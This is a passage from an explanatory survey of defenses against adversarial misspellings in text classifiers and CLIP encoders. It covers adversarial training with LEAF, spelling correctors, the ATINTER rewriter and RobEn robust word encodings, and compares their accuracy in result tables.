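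The double bars stand for the distance between the two vectors. The method does not require labels or retraining of the systems built on CLIP.

To find x′, LEAF shortens both stages of Charmer's search. It tries a space at each of ρ randomly chosen positions and keeps the position with the highest loss. It then tries ρ randomly chosen characters at that position and keeps the one with the highest loss. This takes about 2ρ calls per edit regardless of the sentence's length, or 100 calls for ρ = 50. Because every sentence needs the same number of calls, LEAF can process a whole batch at once. With ρ = 1, the edit is random because each stage has only one candidate.

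Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues compared the two searches by training a small CLIP model for one pass through the data. They tested it on AG-News, where the task is to sort news texts into four topics. CLIP isn't trained for this task, so they chose one picture for each topic and took the topic of the picture closest to the text as the model's answer. "Under attack" means one edit chosen by Charmer with n = 20.

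| Search used in training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Seconds per batch of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charmer, n = 20 | 76.70% | 60.17% | 118.19 |
| Charmer, n = 1 | 76.37% | 60.20% | 15.17 |
| LEAF, ρ = 50 | 76.63% | 59.80% | 3.23 |
| LEAF, ρ = 20 | 76.87% | 58.30% | 1.83 |

LEAF with ρ = 50 was 37 times as fast as the full Charmer search and lost less than half a point. The final models made 30 passes over 80,000 captions, or 18,750 batches. At the speeds in the table, the searches alone would take about 26 days with Charmer and 17 hours with LEAF. A weaker search seems good enough for training, though the test should use a strong one.

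For a larger CLIP model, whose image encoder had already been trained to resist altered images, LEAF raised AG-News accuracy under a one-character edit from 44.5% to 63.2%, while accuracy on unedited text fell from 78.7% to 78.0%. On SST-2, accuracy under attack rose from 6.8% to 23.2%, still below the roughly 50% that random guessing would give. An attacker who knows the model therefore still succeeds most of the time.

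Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues also tried every possible single edit on 100 news texts to check how close the searches come to the maximum loss. Training had lowered the loss on the worst of these edits too, so the improvement does not depend on the test search missing the same edits as the training search.

### Random edits against searched ones

LEAF allows a direct comparison between random and chosen edits, because only ρ has to change. Random edits (ρ = 1) raised accuracy under attack by 9.9 points, from 44.5% to 54.4%. Chosen edits (ρ = 50) raised it by 18.7 points, so random edits gave about half the benefit. In experiments by Pruthi and colleagues, however, random typos made BERT slightly worse.

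The amount of training may account for part of this. The encoder received about 2.4 million random edits over 30 passes through 80,000 captions, while Pruthi and colleagues added one misspelled copy of each review in a training set of fewer than 9,000. The training targets also differ, since a sentiment label shows only whether the model's answer was right, while matching a vector gives the model a detailed target for every misspelled caption.

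### Edits that create another word

A stronger search also caused an unexpected problem. The table below shows results for the larger CLIP model after training with one edit per caption, with and without a rule against creating new English words. Before this training of the text encoder, the model scored 44.5% on AG-News under attack and 74.7% on unaltered photographs from ImageNet, a standard object-recognition test.

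| ρ | AG-News under attack, no rule | ImageNet, no rule | AG-News under attack, with rule | ImageNet, with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.6% | 74.7% | 54.4% | 74.7% |
| 5 | 62.9% | 72.0% | 58.6% | 74.8% |
| 20 | 65.2% | 67.5% | 60.7% | 73.6% |
| 50 | 66.3% | 65.5% | 63.2% | 72.6% |

Training on misspelled text can affect how CLIP classifies photographs. CLIP compares a photograph's vector with those of phrases such as "a photo of a bear" and chooses the closest, so it needs distinct vectors for the names of different things. An unconstrained search for character edits can turn "bear" into "beer", "stop" into "shop" or "wave" into "pave". The training objective then pulls the vector for "beer" toward the one for "bear", even though the words mean different things. Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues found that the vectors of the phrases for ten ImageNet classes moved closer together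 as the search got stronger.

This explains why random edits did not reduce ImageNet accuracy. A random edit seldom produces another word, but a search for the edits that change the vector most will favor those that do. Testing on AG-News alone would not have revealed the damage, because its four topics are so broad that losing the distinctions between a few nouns hardly matters.

The rule accepts an edit only if the new sentence contains fewer dictionary words than the old one, so the edit has to break a word without making another. At ρ = 50, the rule raised the score by 7.1 points on ImageNet and lowered it by 3.1 points on AG-News under attack, where the test attacker did not have to follow the rule. The rule can still accept edits that create uncommon words missing from the dictionary, such as "Smurf".

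### Larger numbers of edits and generated images

LEAF trains on single edits but also gives some protection against multiple edits. On AG-News, the accuracy of the model without LEAF training was close to zero from four edits on, while the LEAF model was more accurate at every edit distance up to five. Training with two edits instead of one raised accuracy at one edit only from 63.2% to 63.5% and lowered ImageNet accuracy by another 2.1 points.

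Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues also put their encoders into the image generators Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Stable Diffusion XL, without retraining the rest of either model. The attacker edited captions to move the captions' vectors as far as possible, again without creating new words. The scores below measure how well the generated image matches the original caption, according to another CLIP model.

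| Edits | Version 1.5, original | Version 1.5, LEAF | XL, original | XL, LEAF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.50 | 31.00 | 31.90 | 31.80 |
| 1 | 27.53 | 27.96 | 28.33 | 29.37 |
| 2 | 22.96 | 25.23 | 24.65 | 27.14 |
| 3 | 19.45 | 22.59 | 21.45 | 24.69 |
| 4 | 17.42 | 20.25 | 19.07 | 22.45 |

With the original encoder, two edits to a prompt about a grizzly bear were enough to produce an image involving a footballer. The LEAF encoders reduced the damage at every edit distance, with little loss on correct captions. In both generators, though, three edits with LEAF did about as much harm as two without it. An attacker with no firm limit on edits can therefore offset the defense by making one more edit.

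Image search showed a similar gain. The original CLIP model and the LEAF model both ranked the right image first for 49% of unedited queries. When an attacker made two character edits to bring a query's embedding closer to that of an unrelated sentence, this fell to 31% for the original model and 40% for the LEAF model.

Neither study trained a model that writes text, but such models have the same weakness, at least when they act as classifiers. A faster version of Charmer changed 95% of the correct answers that Llama 2-Chat 7B, a chat model from Meta, gave on SST-2, with an average of 2.55 edits. Training such a model this way would take a lot of compute, because every call in the search runs a network with billions of weights. Free-form answers would also need a different training target, since two good replies to the same question can use different words.

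## Correcting spelling before the model reads the text

Unlike adversarial training, a spelling corrector leaves the model's weights unchanged and changes the text instead. If W is the corrector and C the classifier, the system's output for a text x is C(W(x)). One corrector can serve several classifiers, and it can learn from any correctly spelled text, since a program can misspell the text and keep the original as the right answer. The corrector can therefore learn from every word in a film review, which provides only one sentiment label. Pruthi and colleagues suggest that this direct training signal is why correction protected BERT better than adversarial training did.

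### Weighing likely typos against likely words

The classic method treats a typo as a correct word that has passed through a "noisy channel", such as a hurried typist. Given the typed string x, the corrector looks for the word w with the highest value of

P(x | w) × P(w)

Here P(w) is the probability of the word w, and P(x | w) is the probability that someone who means w will type x. By Bayes' rule, the product of the two ranks the candidates in the same order as P(w | x), the probability that someone who typed x meant w.

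Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Spelling Correction and the Noisy Channel*, work through the typo "acress". The corrector lists the dictionary words that are one edit away, then estimates P(x | w) from a collection of typos. For "actress", it divides the number of times people typed "c" for "ct" by the number of times "ct" should have appeared. These are the four highest-scoring candidates:

| Candidate | Typing error | Probability of the error | Probability of the word | Product × 10⁹ |
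|---|---|---|---|---|
| across | "e" for "o" | 0.0000093 | 0.000299 | 2.8 |
| actress | "t" left out | 0.000117 | 0.0000231 | 2.7 |
| acres | extra "s" | 0.0000321 | 0.0000318 | 1.0 |
| access | "r" for "c" | 0.000000209 | 0.0000916 | 0.019 |

Dropping the "t" from "actress" is a likelier way to produce "acress" than typing "e" for the "o" in "across", but "across" is 13 times as common, so it scores slightly higher. The writer meant "actress", since the typo appears in the phrase "versatile acress whose". Replacing P(w), the word's overall probability, with its probability in context corrects the mistake. "Actress" and "across" are equally likely after "versatile", but "whose" follows "actress" with probability 0.001 and "across" with probability 0.000006. Combined with the likelihood of each typo, these figures make "actress" about 2,100 times as probable as "across".

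A basic corrector examines only strings that are missing from its dictionary, so it misses typos that are themselves English words. Jurafsky and Martin cite estimates that these make up 25% to 40% of spelling errors. A more thorough corrector checks every word, but it has to assume how often people mistype. In the phrase "two of thew", the last word could be a typo for "the" or the rare word "thew", meaning muscular strength. If people mistype one word in 20, "the" scores 333 and "thew" scores 9.45, so the corrector chooses "the". If they mistype only one in 1,000, the score for "the" falls proportionally to about 6.7, below the score for "thew", and the corrector keeps "thew".

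All these probabilities describe accidental typos, so they don't predict what an attacker will type. The version without context always changes "acress" to "across".

### A network that ignores the order of inner letters

In *Robsut Wrod Reocginiton via Semi-Character Recurrent Neural Network*, Sakaguchi, Duh and colleagues (2016) used a neural network instead of explicit probabilities. The network's input for each word has three parts. The first and last are one-hot vectors for the word's first and last letters, each with a 1 for that letter and 0 for every other character. The middle part counts the inner letters without recording their order.

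| Typed word | First letter | Inner letters | Last letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| beautiful | b | a, e, f, i, t, u, u | l |
| beuatiful | b | a, e, f, i, t, u, u | l |
| beautful | b | a, e, f, t, u, u | l |
| beautxiful | b | a, e, f, i, t, u, u, x | l |

The first two rows are identical, so swapping inner letters cannot change the network's output. Such swaps don't change Sperduti and Moreo's sorted spellings either. The network has an advantage with other edits, though, because dropping or adding a letter changes only one count. The input stays close to the original, so the network can learn that both belong to the same word.

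With an alphabet of 76 characters, each word becomes a list of 228 numbers. An LSTM, a network that carries information from one word to the next, processes the lists in order, gives a probability for each of 10,000 known words, and outputs the most probable one. Sakaguchi and colleagues ran the network only from left to right, while Pruthi and colleagues used a bidirectional LSTM so that it could also use later words.

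In tests on English text in which every longer word had an error, the network restored 99% of words with shuffled inner letters, 97% of those with an added letter and 86% of those with a missing letter. Enchant, an ordinary spelling checker, restored 57%, 89% and 37% respectively. Missing letters are the hardest to correct because deleting a letter removes information. "Mss" could be "mess", "mass" or "miss", and "place" without its "l" becomes "pace". Apart from capitalization errors, most of the network's mistakes on shuffled words came from confusing anagrams such as "there" and "three".

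### Words missing from the corrector's list

Pruthi and colleagues point out that Sakaguchi and colleagues scored only words on the network's list. An attacker has no reason to respect that restriction, and rare words make good targets. In the film reviews that Pruthi and colleagues used, about 5% of the test words never occurred in the training reviews. Their corrector covered 10,000 words and returned a placeholder when it judged a word to be outside the list. They tried three ways of replacing the placeholder:

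- Pass-through keeps the word as typed, including any misspelling.
- The neutral strategy substitutes "a", which is about equally common in positive and negative reviews.
- The background strategy consults a second corrector, which they trained on 54,000 other film reviews with a vocabulary of 78,470 words.

The correctors were trained on all four kinds of inner edit and tested on reviews in which every longer word was misspelled. The background strategy had the lowest word error rate (the share of words that came out wrong), at 6.9%. Using the large corrector for every word gave a rate of 8.7%, because that corrector chooses from many more words and learned their frequencies from different reviews.

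The table below compares these rates with BERT's accuracy when an attacker chose one or two edits per review. After the Deadline is an open-source spelling corrector.

| Corrector | Word error rate | Sensitivity | Clean accuracy | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |
| After the Deadline | 11.2% | – | 89.0% | 67.0% | 55.0% |
| Pass-through | 10.2% | 30.3% | 89.8% | 68.0% | 58.5% |
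| Background | 6.9% | 14.7% | 89.3% | 73.0% | 67.5% |
| Neutral | 10.6% | 11.3% | 88.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

All four correctors did much better than adversarial training, which reached only 47.0% accuracy against one edit. The neutral strategy gave the highest accuracy under attack but lowered accuracy on clean text by 2 points. When the attacker could only swap letters, the neutral strategy's accuracy stayed at 88.3% even after two edits, as expected when swaps don't change the corrector's input.

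### Why the most accurate corrector was not the most robust

The background strategy made the fewest mistakes, yet the neutral one protected BERT slightly better. Pruthi and colleagues explain this with a quantity they call sensitivity, the share of distinct outputs that an attacker can produce by misspelling a text. For n misspelled versions s′₁, …, s′ₙ of a sentence s, it is

S = average over s of [ number of distinct values among V(W(s′₁)), …, V(W(s′ₙ)) ] / n

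V converts the corrected text into the classifier's input. Two corrections count as different only if the classifier receives different inputs.

Suppose an attacker tries 200 misspellings of "beautiful". The corrector turns 150 into "beautiful" and 40 into "bountiful", and returns the placeholder for the other 10. With the neutral strategy, those 10 all become "a", so the classifier receives three different inputs and the sensitivity is 3/200, or 1.5%. With pass-through, the 10 misspellings stay as they are, so the classifier receives 12 different inputs and the sensitivity is 6%.

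The clearest evidence comes from comparing the pass-through and neutral strategies. Their error rates were almost equal, but pass-through had nearly three times the sensitivity and left BERT 7 points less accurate after one edit. The background strategy can turn different misspellings of an unknown word into different real words, some of which may sound positive or negative, whereas the neutral strategy's "a" is harmless. But the background strategy was only 2 points worse than the neutral one after one edit and half a point worse after two, so that comparison alone would be weak evidence.

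A further check used a classifier with a fixed word list, which replaces every unknown word with the same placeholder, so pass-through gives the attacker no extra inputs. The background strategy made fewer correction mistakes but had higher sensitivity (13.1% against 11.3%) and lower accuracy after one edit (59.6% against 63.2%).

Sensitivity cannot be the only goal, since a corrector that replaced every word with "a" would have the lowest possible value and be useless. The neutral strategy has a milder form of this problem. Pruthi and colleagues also tested BERT on 200 pairs of sentences, where the task was to decide whether both meant the same thing:

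| Corrector | Clean accuracy | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0% | 60.0% | 31.0% |
| Pass-through | 89.0% | 84.5% | 81.5% |
| Neutral | 84.0% | 82.5% | 82.5% |

The neutral strategy lost 5 points on clean text because it replaced some correctly spelled names, which often matter when comparing two sentences. Pass-through had no such loss and was about as robust, with the two strategies differing by only a few sentence pairs under attack. The choice between them depends on whether the task needs rare words.

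Both experiments allowed at most two edits to inner letters. Jones and colleagues found that accuracy with this type of corrector averaged only 35.3% over six tasks when the attacker could edit every word. Edits to a word's first or last letter are also a risk, because the network's input records those letters exactly.

### Restoring words from the rest of the sentence

The networks above look mainly at the letters of each word. Keller, Mackensen and Eger (2021), in *BERT-Defense*, gave context a larger role by combining edit distance with BERT's ability to fill gaps in a sentence. Their corrector works as follows:

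1. Compare each typed string with the entries in BERT's vocabulary, and give an entry at edit distance d a weight proportional to e^(−d). An exact match has a weight of 1, one edit gives 0.37 and two give 0.14.
2. Hide one word and let BERT estimate how well each entry fits the gap.
3. Multiply the weights from the first step by BERT's estimates.
4. Move on to another word, with the updated probabilities as its context, and repeat.

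This corrector also uses the noisy channel model, with edit distance in place of P(x | w) and BERT in place of P(w). The string "larg" is one edit from "large", "lard" and "lark", so all three start with equal weights, but BERT should give "large" the highest probability before "dogs". The corrector also tries several ways of dividing a string into words, so it can repair "runningin". A second language model, GPT, helps choose among the resulting sentences.

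Keller and colleagues tested this method on 400 sentences with ten kinds of change, including missing vowels, phonetic spellings, missing spaces and look-alike characters. For most kinds, the method perfectly restored 15 to 35 percentage points more sentences than a simple spelling checker or the corrector of Pruthi and colleagues. Pruthi's corrector did equally well on shuffled inner letters, which it was built to handle. A version of the method with extra rules for particular changes, such as a smaller penalty for restoring vowels, performed about as well as 27 crowd workers.

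Context can also make the corrector choose the wrong words. BERT-Defense turned "Two larg dog runnin in some grass" into "a large dog running in some grass", which is grammatical but changes two dogs to one. The corrector of Pruthi and colleagues left "larg" and "runnin" unchanged, so at least the errors stayed visible. On clean text, BERT-Defense introduced fewer mistakes than their corrector but more than the simple spelling checker.

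In this test, Keller and colleagues made random changes to sentences and measured how well the corrector restored them, but didn't run a classifier on the restored text. The comparison of background and neutral strategies shows that good restoration doesn't guarantee robustness. The test is therefore better evidence of how the corrector handles noisy text than of how it would handle an attacker who searches for failures.

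Other defenses use language models to rewrite text without specifically looking for misspellings. One method hides some of the tokens and has a model like BERT fill them in, which may remove an attacker's changes. The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) reports that this method improves accuracy against both word substitutions and DeepWordBug, an attack that edits characters.

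### A rewriter trained on attacks

In *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite*, Gupta, Blum and colleagues (2023) trained a model called ATINTER to undo attacks. They started from T5, a language model that turns one text into another. They ran the word-substitution attack TextFooler on their training texts and taught T5 to recover the original from every intermediate version and the final one. They also trained it to copy unaltered texts.

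ATINTER was therefore not trained on misspellings. The table shows how it changed BERT's clean accuracy and the attack success rate (ASR) on film reviews (SST-2), news topics (AG News) and sentence pairs (MNLI).

| Test | Clean accuracy | ASR, character edits | ASR, word substitutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 92.4% → 92.0% | 81.4% → 74.7% | 95.2% → 76.0% |
| AG News | 94.9% → 94.7% | 61.1% → 50.3% | 81.8% → 27.0% |
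| MNLI | 83.5% → 83.0% | 95.8% → 90.5% | 98.9% → 83.9% |

The rewriter barely changed accuracy on clean text, but it helped much less against DeepWordBug's character edits than against the word substitutions it had learned to reverse. Training on random typos had a similar limit.

Larger rewriters worked better. Averaged over five attacks on SST-2, the attack success rate was 79.6% without a defense, 78.1% with a 60-million-parameter rewriter and 54.1% with a 3-billion-parameter one. The standard rewriter, with 220 million parameters, already took 95 milliseconds per text, compared with 22 milliseconds for a defense that retrained part of the classifier.

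A determined attacker could probably succeed more often than these rates suggest. DeepWordBug used only about 38 queries per film review against ATINTER (35 against BERT alone), whereas Charmer uses about 2,000 for a single edit. Gupta and colleagues argue that their rewriter is hard to attack because an attacker sees only the classifier's scores, but they did not test an attack aimed at the rewriter, and they advise anyone using it to check.

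### Large language models as correctors

Large language models can also correct spelling, but recent measurements concern ordinary spelling errors. *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* reported in early 2025 that researchers had mostly studied how these models handle misspellings, without developing methods specifically to fix the problem.

In *LMSpell*, Gunathilake, Karunarathna and colleagues (2025) compared language models with conventional spelling checkers in nine languages other than English. They trained each model on about 5,000 sentences per language. Their score, F0.5, combines the share of corrections that were right with the share of errors fixed. It gives more weight to the first because they consider a wrong correction worse than a missed error. The table shows some results for JamSpell, a conventional checker, and for two Google models with 270 million and 9 billion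 parameters.

| Language | JamSpell | Gemma 3 270M | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 47.0 | 69.1 | 87.2 |
| Korean | 18.3 | 94.1 | 95.1 |
| Turkish | 32.6 | 38.1 | 75.5 |
| Sinhala | 36.9 | 58.4 | 62.3 |
| Bulgarian | 42.0 | 33.6 | 48.7 |

Even the small model beat JamSpell in every language except Bulgarian. More training data also helped. With about 511,000 Sinhala sentences, the small model reached 78.6 and the large one 82.9, against 67.2 for JamSpell. But a language model rewrites the whole sentence, so it can add words or change ones that were spelled correctly. Gunathilake and colleagues had to write a scoring program to allow for these changes.

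A larger model does not necessarily make fewer unnecessary corrections. *Mixture of Small and Large Models for Chinese Spelling Check* (2025) reports that a small specialized corrector and a large language model both had a false-positive rate (how often they changed correct text) of 8.3% on one Chinese test set. Combining their predictions lowered the rate to 4.1%. Larger language models from the same family were not consistently better. The errors in these tests were not chosen to fool the correctors, so the scores do not show how well the models would defend against an attacker.

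### What correction destroys

Correcting accidental errors in specialized text can do more good than harm. *A Scoping Review of Natural Language Processing in Addressing Medically Inaccurate Information* (2025) describes a study in which a corrector based on a masked language model, which fills in missing words as BERT does, raised the score for recognizing medical terms in surgical pathology records from 0.60 to 0.85. The review also notes that developers prefer correctors that make few false corrections, even if they miss some errors.

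Spelling correctors most often make mistakes on names and new words, because they tend to replace rare words with common ones. Jurafsky and Martin cite a test in which a dictionary of 100,000 words covered only 73% of the different words in a collection of web searches. The missing words included "xbox" and "mallorca". Larger dictionaries help, and phones can add the names in their owner's address book, but a larger dictionary also gives an attacker more ways to change a word into another real word, which the corrector may miss.

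Correcting slang may lose information even when the corrector identifies the right standard word. Sakaguchi and colleagues suggest using their network to turn "Cooooolll" into "Cool", which removes the writer's emphasis. In *Social Perceptions of English Spelling Variation on Twitter* (2025), most of the language models tested gave the standard form of every nonstandard spelling. Standardizing the spelling is useful for finding a word's meaning, but less useful for a classifier that has to judge tone.

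A spelling corrector can introduce errors into correctly typed dialect or code. The Scots word "hame" means "home", but a corrector trained on standard English could change it to "same" or "name", which are also one edit away, and so alter the meaning of the sentence. In Python, "elif" introduces a further condition, and changing it to "elf" stops the program from running.

Careful correctors reduce these losses by requiring strong evidence before they change anything. In the noisy-channel version, the corrector replaces x with w only if

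log P(w | x) − log P(x | x) > θ

where P(x | x) is the probability that the writer meant exactly what is on the page. Raising the threshold θ protects more names, slang and code. It also leaves more deliberate misspellings in the text, and an attacker who knows the threshold can look for ones that fall just below it.

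## Mapping a word and its misspellings to one code

A spelling corrector tries to recover the word the writer meant. A classifier can be robust without this, as long as a word and all its misspellings reach it as the same input. Jones and colleagues built their defense, robust encodings (RobEn), on this weaker requirement. If "movie", "moviie" and "mvie" all become one code, the classifier can't treat them differently, so an attacker gains nothing by choosing among them.

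A fixed function α replaces each word of a text x with a code, and a classifier g takes the codes as input and outputs g(α(x)). Jones and colleagues constructed α once, from word frequencies and a list of allowed typos, and reused it for every task. They trained g on encoded text in the usual way, without misspelled examples. The allowed typos are one edit to the inner letters of each word, which gives "the movie was miserable" about 432 million variants.

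The function encodes each word separately. It starts from the 100,000 most frequent words in a large collection of American English and sorts them into clusters, each with its own code. Strings outside the list follow two rules:

- A typo of one or more listed words gets the code of the most frequent of them. For example, "aet" could be "at" with an added letter or "abet" with a missing one, so it gets the code of "at".
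- Any other string gets a shared placeholder.

A listed word always gets its own cluster's code, even when someone typed it by mistake. Typing "weak" for "week" therefore does no harm if the two words share a cluster, but then the classifier can't tell them apart in correct text either.

### Stability and fidelity

Grouping words requires a compromise between stability and fidelity. An encoding has high stability if misspelling a word rarely changes its code. It has high fidelity if different words keep different codes, so that a classifier can still classify text accurately.

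The mapping has to both ignore typos and keep different words distinct. If the whole vocabulary shares one cluster, misspelling a listed word as another listed word, or as a typo of one, changes nothing, but "the movie was miserable" and "the movie was wonderful" become identical. If every word has its own cluster, the classifier keeps all the distinctions between words, but an attacker can type "aet" for "abet" and give it the code of "at".

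To put numbers on this, let ρ(w) be the relative frequency of the word w, and let |B_π(w)| be the number of different codes that w and its allowed misspellings can receive. The stability of a clustering C is

Stab(C) = − sum over all words w of ρ(w) × |B_π(w)|

This is minus the average number of codes an attacker can reach from one word, so the best possible value is −1. Pruthi and colleagues measured a similar quantity for spelling correctors, called sensitivity, which also counts the distinct inputs an attacker can produce.

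For fidelity, each word w has a vector v_w with a 1 in its own position and 0 everywhere else. The vector μ of a cluster is the average of its members' vectors, weighted by frequency. The fidelity is

Fid(C) = − sum over all words w of ρ(w) × ‖v_w − μ_c(w)‖²

where c(w) is the cluster that contains w. It is 0 when every word has its own code. The weighting imitates what happens in training. If "at" and "abet" share a code, nearly every training sentence with that code contains "at", so the classifier learns to treat the code as "at". Sentences with "at" lose almost nothing, while the few sentences with "abet" suffer.

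Jones and colleagues combine the two measures with a weight γ between 0 and 1 and look for a clustering with a high value of

Φ(C) = γ Fid(C) + (1 − γ) Stab(C)

Take a vocabulary of just two words, with frequencies 0.9 and 0.1, that share one typo. If they have separate codes, the typo goes to the frequent word. That word can reach only its own code, while the rare word can reach both:

Stab = −(0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2) = −1.1 and Fid = 0

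If the words share a code, Stab rises to −1. The cluster's vector is (0.9, 0.1), which lies at a squared distance of 0.02 from the frequent word's vector (1, 0) and 1.62 from the rare word's vector (0, 1):

Fid = −(0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 1.62) = −0.18

So Φ is −1 + 0.82γ if the words are merged and −1.1 + 1.1γ if they are kept separate. Merging gives the higher Φ when 0.28γ is less than 0.1, or when γ is below about 0.36.

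The limit is 0.5 for two equally common words and falls toward one third as one becomes much more common than the other. Jones and colleagues used γ = 0.3, so their objective favors merging any two words that share a typo only with each other. Their choice of γ matters only in larger groups.

### Building the clusters

The simpler of the two encodings ignores fidelity. It treats the vocabulary as a graph, links any two words that share a typo, and gives one code to each connected component, meaning all the words joined by a chain of links. Each vocabulary word and its typos then map to a single code, so Stab is −1.

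Chains of shared typos can give the same code to words that have little in common. "At" and "about" share no typo, but each shares one with "abet", so all three get the same code. Protecting the rare word "abet" in this way removes the distinction between "at" and "about", which are both very common.

The second encoding avoids such mergers through agglomerative clustering, which works as follows:

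1. Put every word in its own cluster.
2. Consider each pair of clusters that a line in the graph connects.
3. Merge the pair that raises Φ the most.
4. Repeat until no merger would raise Φ.

Suppose a small vocabulary consists of "at" (50% of the text), "about" (49%) and "abet" (1%). With γ = 0.3, merging "abet" with one of the other two raises the weighted score. Merging the remaining two clusters would raise Stab by only 0.01 and lower Fid by 0.49. After weighting, the gain is 0.007 and the loss is 0.147, so the procedure stops. An attacker can still change the code of "abet", but not the codes of the other two words. Because the procedure considers only the best next step, it may miss the best overall clustering.

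Fid depends on how common words are, not on what they mean. It penalizes merging "week" with "weak" as much as it would penalize merging "color" with "colour" if the two pairs had the same frequencies. Jones and colleagues note that vectors that encode some meaning could replace the zeros and ones, but they wanted to avoid further assumptions.

Each cluster's code is its most frequent word, and the placeholder is the marker that stands for a hidden word in BERT's original training. BERT therefore receives mostly ordinary English words, whose vectors it has already learned. Sperduti and Moreo had to build new tokenizers and train their models from scratch, partly because their alphabetically sorted spellings lack this advantage.

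### Why robust accuracy can be computed exactly

With RobEn, many variants of a sentence lead to the same encoded sentence, and the classifier has to process each encoded sentence only once. The check for one text has four steps:

1. List the allowed misspellings of each word and look up their codes.
2. Keep the distinct codes for each word.
3. Form every combination of these codes, one per word.
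4. Run the classifier on each combination, and count the text as correct only if every answer is right.

For "the movie was miserable", the first step takes 78 + 182 + 78 + 390 = 728 lookups. If "movie" could reach two codes and the other words one each, two runs of the classifier would be enough to check all 432 million variants.

In practice, most inputs have few reachable encodings. With agglomerative clusters, 66% of the film reviews in SST-2 have only one, compared with 25% of inputs in RTE, the dataset with the lowest share. Most inputs in both datasets have fewer than nine. With connected components, the share with only one rises to 87% for SST-2 and 40% for RTE. A few inputs (0.009%) have more than 10,000, and Jones and colleagues counted those as successful attacks.

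The same method can handle an attacker who may edit only some of the words. In each of the six tasks studied, an attacker limited to four words lowered accuracy as much as one with no limit.

### Accuracy on six tasks

The table compares plain BERT, BERT with agglomerative RobEn codes, and BERT reading text already corrected by the neutral version of Pruthi and colleagues' spelling corrector. The task in MRPC and QQP is to decide whether two sentences or questions mean the same thing. In MNLI and RTE, it is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and in QNLI, whether a sentence answers a question.

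| Task | BERT, clean | RobEn, clean | RobEn, robust | Corrector, clean | Corrector, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 93.8% | 83.1% | 80.7% | 89.6% | 53.2% |
| MRPC | 87.7% | 83.8% | 80.9% | 80.9% | 30.1% |
| QQP | 91.3% | 85.0% | 81.4% | 87.6% | 52.0% |
| MNLI | 84.6% | 69.1% | 62.8% | 75.9% | 23.0% |
| QNLI | 88.6% | 76.6% | 71.9% | 80.5% | 32.3% |
| RTE | 71.1% | 59.2% | 49.8% | 54.9% | 21.3% |
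| Average | 86.2% | 76.1% | 71.3% | 78.2% | 35.3% |

RobEn's average robust accuracy is 71.3%, which is 36 points above the corrector's accuracy under attack. The true difference is probably larger, because the corrector's accuracy was measured with a limited search for attacks. The same kind of search gave 73.4% for RobEn, about 2 points too high, even though attackers have few codes to choose from. The overestimate may well be larger for a corrector, whose output can vary much more.

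Mapping words to codes lowers accuracy on clean text by 10.1 points on average. The drop is largest on MNLI (15.5 points), followed by QNLI (12.0), RTE (11.9), SST-2 (10.7), QQP (6.3) and MRPC (3.9). The losses on MNLI and RTE are plausibly large because a single word can decide whether one sentence follows from another, so it matters more if that word shares its code with a different one. In a paraphrase test like MRPC, two sentences that use the same words still get the same codes.

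RobEn's 49.8% on RTE is weak in absolute terms, no better than always giving the same answer. The task has two possible answers, so a program that did this would be right about half the time and perfectly robust.

Still, the corrector lowered accuracy on correct text by 8 points on average, not much less than RobEn did, and on MRPC and RTE it was less accurate than RobEn on such text. A service that expects attacks therefore loses little accuracy on correct text by choosing RobEn over this corrector, but one that faces only occasional typos would lose a lot by choosing RobEn over plain BERT.

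Connected components averaged 72.7% accuracy on clean text and 70.0% robust accuracy. This is surprisingly close to the agglomerative version, given how many words connected components merge. On QQP, their robust accuracy was slightly higher (82.2% against 81.4%).

Jones and colleagues also varied γ on SST-2. At γ = 0, which gives the connected components, clean and robust accuracy were almost equal. The small gap comes from words outside the vocabulary, because an edit can bring such a word close enough to a vocabulary word to change its code. As γ rises, the classifier can distinguish more words and clean accuracy improves, but the gap widens because attackers can reach more codes. Robust accuracy therefore rises and then falls. Robust accuracy on held-out film reviews was highest at γ = 0.3, and Jones and colleagues used that value for all six tasks.

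The guarantee holds only for the typos that went into the clustering.

### When typos only reorder letters

How much clean accuracy RobEn loses depends on which typos it has to cover. Jones and colleagues built a second set of codes for an attacker who can only reorder a word's inner letters. A search for damaging reorderings cut plain BERT's average accuracy from 86.2% to 15.7%. With connected components, BERT's clean and robust accuracy were both 81.4%.

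The two figures agree because reordering inner letters never produces partial overlaps. Two words share all their scrambled forms if they have the same first letter, last letter and collection of inner letters, and otherwise they share none, so long chains like the one from "at" to "about" can't arise. Each cluster corresponds to one of Sperduti and Moreo's sorted spellings, and few English words share one. The same holds for words outside the vocabulary, so an attacker can't change their codes by reordering either.

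Clean accuracy fell by 4.8 points instead of 10.1. It did not fall on MRPC and fell by only 0.6 points on SST-2, but it still fell by 8.4 on MNLI and 9.7 on RTE. The full defense loses more accuracy because it also covers additions, deletions and replacements, which link many more words to each other.

### The missing context

RobEn ignores the surrounding words when it chooses a code. The typo "acress" gets the code of "across", the most common of its neighbors, even in a sentence about a famous actress. A perfect corrector would have more fidelity and at least as much stability, but real correctors make mistakes, and checking whether an attacker can exploit those mistakes requires searching through all the variants.

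Adding context to the encoding would cause the same difficulty. If a word's code depended on its neighbors, editing a neighbor could change the code, so listing the reachable codes for each word separately would no longer be enough. Jones and colleagues don't regard this as a fundamental obstacle, but they leave stable encodings that use context to future work.

Context still helps after encoding, since the classifier processes the whole sequence of codes. Sperduti and Moreo's test of how well BERT distinguishes merged words gives some idea of how much. When "form" was the right word, BERT ranked it above "from" 99.7% of the time, but when "spectre" was right, BERT ranked it above "sceptre" only 39% of the time. The rest of each sentence was intact in that test. In a RobEn sentence, the neighboring words may also share codes with other words, so the classifier has less context to use.

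### Related encodings

Giving each cluster one code also defends against attacks that replace whole words. *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding* (2019) goes through the vocabulary from the most to the least frequent word and gives each word the code of its closest synonym that already has one. The limit on distance involves a similar compromise, since clusters miss real synonyms if it is too strict and include words with different meanings if it is too loose.

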